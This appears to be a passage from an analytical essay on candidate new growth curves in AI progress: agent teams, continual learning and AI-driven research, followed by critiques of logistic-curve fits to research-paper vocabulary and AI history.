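Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this candidate in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave a model with 27 billion weights 12 long tasks, such as speeding up GPU programs and formalising a mathematical proof. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt. On 10 of the 12 tasks, ten teams of ten agents, each team sharing its own forum, beat the best of 100 agents working alone. The average score was 27% higher. On the proof task, the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

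A simple formula explains much of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is:

V = μ + σ · a_N

Here a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, the formula gives:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Attempts | a_N | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 2.51 | 81.7 |
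| Teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 1.54 | 92.1 |

Teams get fewer attempts, but their much higher mean score more than makes up for it. The formula predicts an advantage of 13%, and the measured advantage was 17%. It predicted the winner in nine of the 12 tasks. It works poorly where scores are far from a bell curve, for instance when many agents fail completely.

On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them, a single team of 100 agents scored lower than a single team of 64. Adding more small teams keeps helping, but with diminishing returns. The value of a_N rises from 1.54 with 10 teams to 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. This curve has no slow start, so it is not an S-curve.

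Many earlier claims that teams outperform single models came from unfair comparisons. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found that they often compared a team with one answer from a single model. Of 123 such comparisons that the team won, 53 became ties or losses once the single model could sample several answers. In one of the studies, single answers were right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents reached 71.5%, and a majority vote among the same agents' first answers, before any debate, reached 74.7%.

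*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that carry out tasks. A team of specialised agents with two to three times as much compute only tied with a single agent, at 73.9%.

These negative results are compatible with the gains on long tasks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all agents receive the same information and get no outside feedback, their messages cannot add information about the answer. Talking is then just one way to use compute, and voting may be a better one. In the 12-hour tasks, agents ran experiments and saw their scores, so each could learn something the others did not know.

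More agents therefore help only if they contribute something new. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a scaling law for how much they add, named after the finding that people pull less hard on a rope as their group grows. The law uses a small trial to estimate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. More agents still help if an exponent in the law is positive, but the benefit soon reaches a hard limit if the exponent is near zero.

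*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) found that teams of agents beat single agents on long programming tasks but cost three to seven times as much. A mixed team of 17 agents came within 1.4 points of a strong team of five for 70% less money, so better design can reduce the cost.

Teams have their own method, but like reasoning models, they use compute at the time of answering and are judged by scores on tasks that a program can check. Wang and colleagues class teams as a form of test-time compute. Unless teams start to do well on work that a program cannot score, they are best counted as a later part of the reasoning curve.

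### Continual learning

Today's models stop learning when training ends. They can use notes from earlier work, but their weights stay the same. A model with continual learning would keep learning from its use by updating its weights. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the network learned earlier.

In theory, this is the most distinct of the three candidates. Its new resource would be experience gathered after release, and its measure of success would be how much a model improves at a job with practice. Google Research has proposed a design called nested learning, which treats a network as several learning processes that update at different speeds. 新智元's *终结Transformer统治！清华姚班校友出手，剑指AI「灾难性遗忘」* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as a possible breakthrough on forgetting. Google's researchers tested a model of this type, Hope,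 on language modelling and remembering long texts.

Continual learning has precursors but has not yet taken off as an S-curve. No result has beaten the best existing approach on a shared measure and made other laboratories change course. In September 2026, Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026) still described it as a bet by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton and a co-founder of OpenAI. TheSequence notes that laboratories have improved their models' memory with software around the transformer. If that software proves good enough, they will have less reason to change how models learn.

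### AI-driven research

The case for counting AI-driven research rests mostly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. The comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already included the rise of reasoning models, so this speed-up came on top of that one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

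The size of the speed-up is much less certain than these statements suggest. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot fully check these figures because Anthropic made redactions, which it told METR were meant to avoid helping competitors. Lorica adds that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the faster pace began. That makes October 2025 a doubtful take-off date for AI-driven research.

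A more basic objection is that AI-driven research helps laboratories improve pretraining, reinforcement learning and everything else sooner, but is not itself a way to build a model. In the logistic formula, it mainly raises the growth rate, r, of existing curves, although it could also lead to the method behind a new one. The first five curves all had a product that outsiders could test against the previous best. The evidence for AI-driven research as a curve is faster improvement, which a new method could also produce.

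Whether the intervals between landmarks are still getting shorter depends on which candidate is counted as the sixth curve. If it is AI-driven research, with its takeoff dated to October 2025, the intervals are 56, 35, 30, 22 and 13 months, each shorter than the one before. If it is agent teams, dated to the results of autumn 2026, the last interval is at least 25 months, which is longer than the 22 months before it. AI-driven research fits the shortening pattern best, but it is also the candidate least like the earlier curves.

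### Counting ideas in research papers

A study of about 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 supports the claim of shorter cycles without relying on a list of famous models. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, by Lu and colleagues, treats every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea is stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It counts as dead after three years without being stable, but it can become active again later. The active ideas in a given year are those that have ever been stable and are not dead.

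Lu and colleagues fitted a logistic curve with a decaying tail to this number:

L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t₀)))

V(t) = L(t) up to year t_d, and L(t) · e^(-s(t - t_d)) afterwards

Here n₀ is the starting level, K the room for new ideas, t_d the year decline begins and s the rate of decline. They conclude that each breakthrough raised the ceiling but that the later cycles "saturate earlier and exhaust more sharply". Their explanation is that a big success draws so many researchers to one approach that few other ideas are left for building the next. If so, shorter cycles would be bad news, because longer gaps should follow them.

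The fits are weak evidence that the cycles are getting shorter. Lu and colleagues chose the breaks in advance and fitted separate curves to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. The middle cycle could last at most six years, while the one before it had more than two decades, so part of the shortening comes from the choice of periods. A fairer test would estimate the break years from the data, or check whether arbitrary break years fit just as well.

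The middle period also has only six yearly counts, and the formula has six adjustable numbers (n₀, K, r, t₀, t_d and s). A curve that flexible can pass close to almost any smooth run of six points, so a good fit there shows very little. The estimate of the decline depends on the last year or two.

The rule for stable ideas creates a different problem at the end of the data. An idea counts for 2024 only if ten papers also use it in 2025, but the database copy dates from December 2025, when some of that year's papers were still missing. Rare and new ideas are the most likely to fall short. The active count for 2024 therefore gains too few new ideas. It also loses some old ones, because an idea last stable in 2021 counts as dead if it misses 2024 as well. No idea can qualify for 2025, because there are no papers from 2026. Lu and colleagues could measure the error by cutting off their data in,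 say, December 2019 and checking whether a false decline appears in 2018.

This problem is worst for the most striking claims, because the decline after the transformer and the early downturn under large language models both fall in the latest years. The method description does not give the language-model cycle its own period. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the years since 2022 are too few for a definite conclusion. They got similar results with other ways of extracting nouns, but they kept the same break years and rule in those checks.

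Some of their evidence does not have this problem. The share of new ideas had already fallen in the years after AlexNet, well before the data ends. In structural biology, too, new ideas began to decline before late 2015, just as a new kind of electron microscopy was gaining recognition. The rises and falls in new vocabulary after a breakthrough may therefore be real, even if it is not established that they are speeding up.

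Their measure of how narrowly researchers focus, a Gini coefficient, is also more convincing than the fitted curves. It is 0 if papers spread evenly over all keywords and close to 1 if they concentrate on a few. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. It did not visibly change after AlexNet, so this series shows one break rather than a succession of cycles.

Models can also improve while the vocabulary shrinks. The ECI and time horizons rose faster from 2024, while the number of active ideas seemed to decline. Leading companies now keep much of their research secret, so published papers are a poor record of it.

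### One curve since 2008

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, used similar data and found a single long cycle where Lu and colleagues found several short ones. They added up logistic curves to fit the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ a_i / (1 + e^(-(t - m_i)/w_i))

Jin and colleagues describe each wave by its ceiling, midpoint and width. Their three waves have midpoints in about 1957, 1993 and 2024. The third covers all of deep learning, and they regard large language models as its continuation. They then fitted one logistic curve to the number of AI papers posted online from 2008 to 2023. That curve also has its midpoint in about 2024, and they expect the wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts another.

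On this view the waves overlap, as most of the five curves do, but they last for decades. The intervals between their midpoints are 36 and 31 years. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and the five-year difference is small compared with the width of the waves.

The fits have weaknesses. The data end in 2023, just before the supposed midpoint, which makes it hard to estimate a logistic curve's ceiling. The fit for papers on language puts the fastest growth in about 2022, which implies that growth was slowing just as ChatGPT brought many new researchers into the field. A rival formula with no separate waves, borrowed from the study of financial bubbles, matched the number of AI systems almost equally well. The two had AIC scores of 168.9 and 168.6, while a single logistic curve did far worse, at 371.

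A single simple S-curve does not fit the history since 1950, but the study did not test whether one fits the years since 2008. Lu and colleagues assumed a break in 2012 and another in 2017, while Jin and colleagues assumed none. To find out whether cycles are shortening, a study would have to compare both assumptions on the same data and test them on years that neither fit used.
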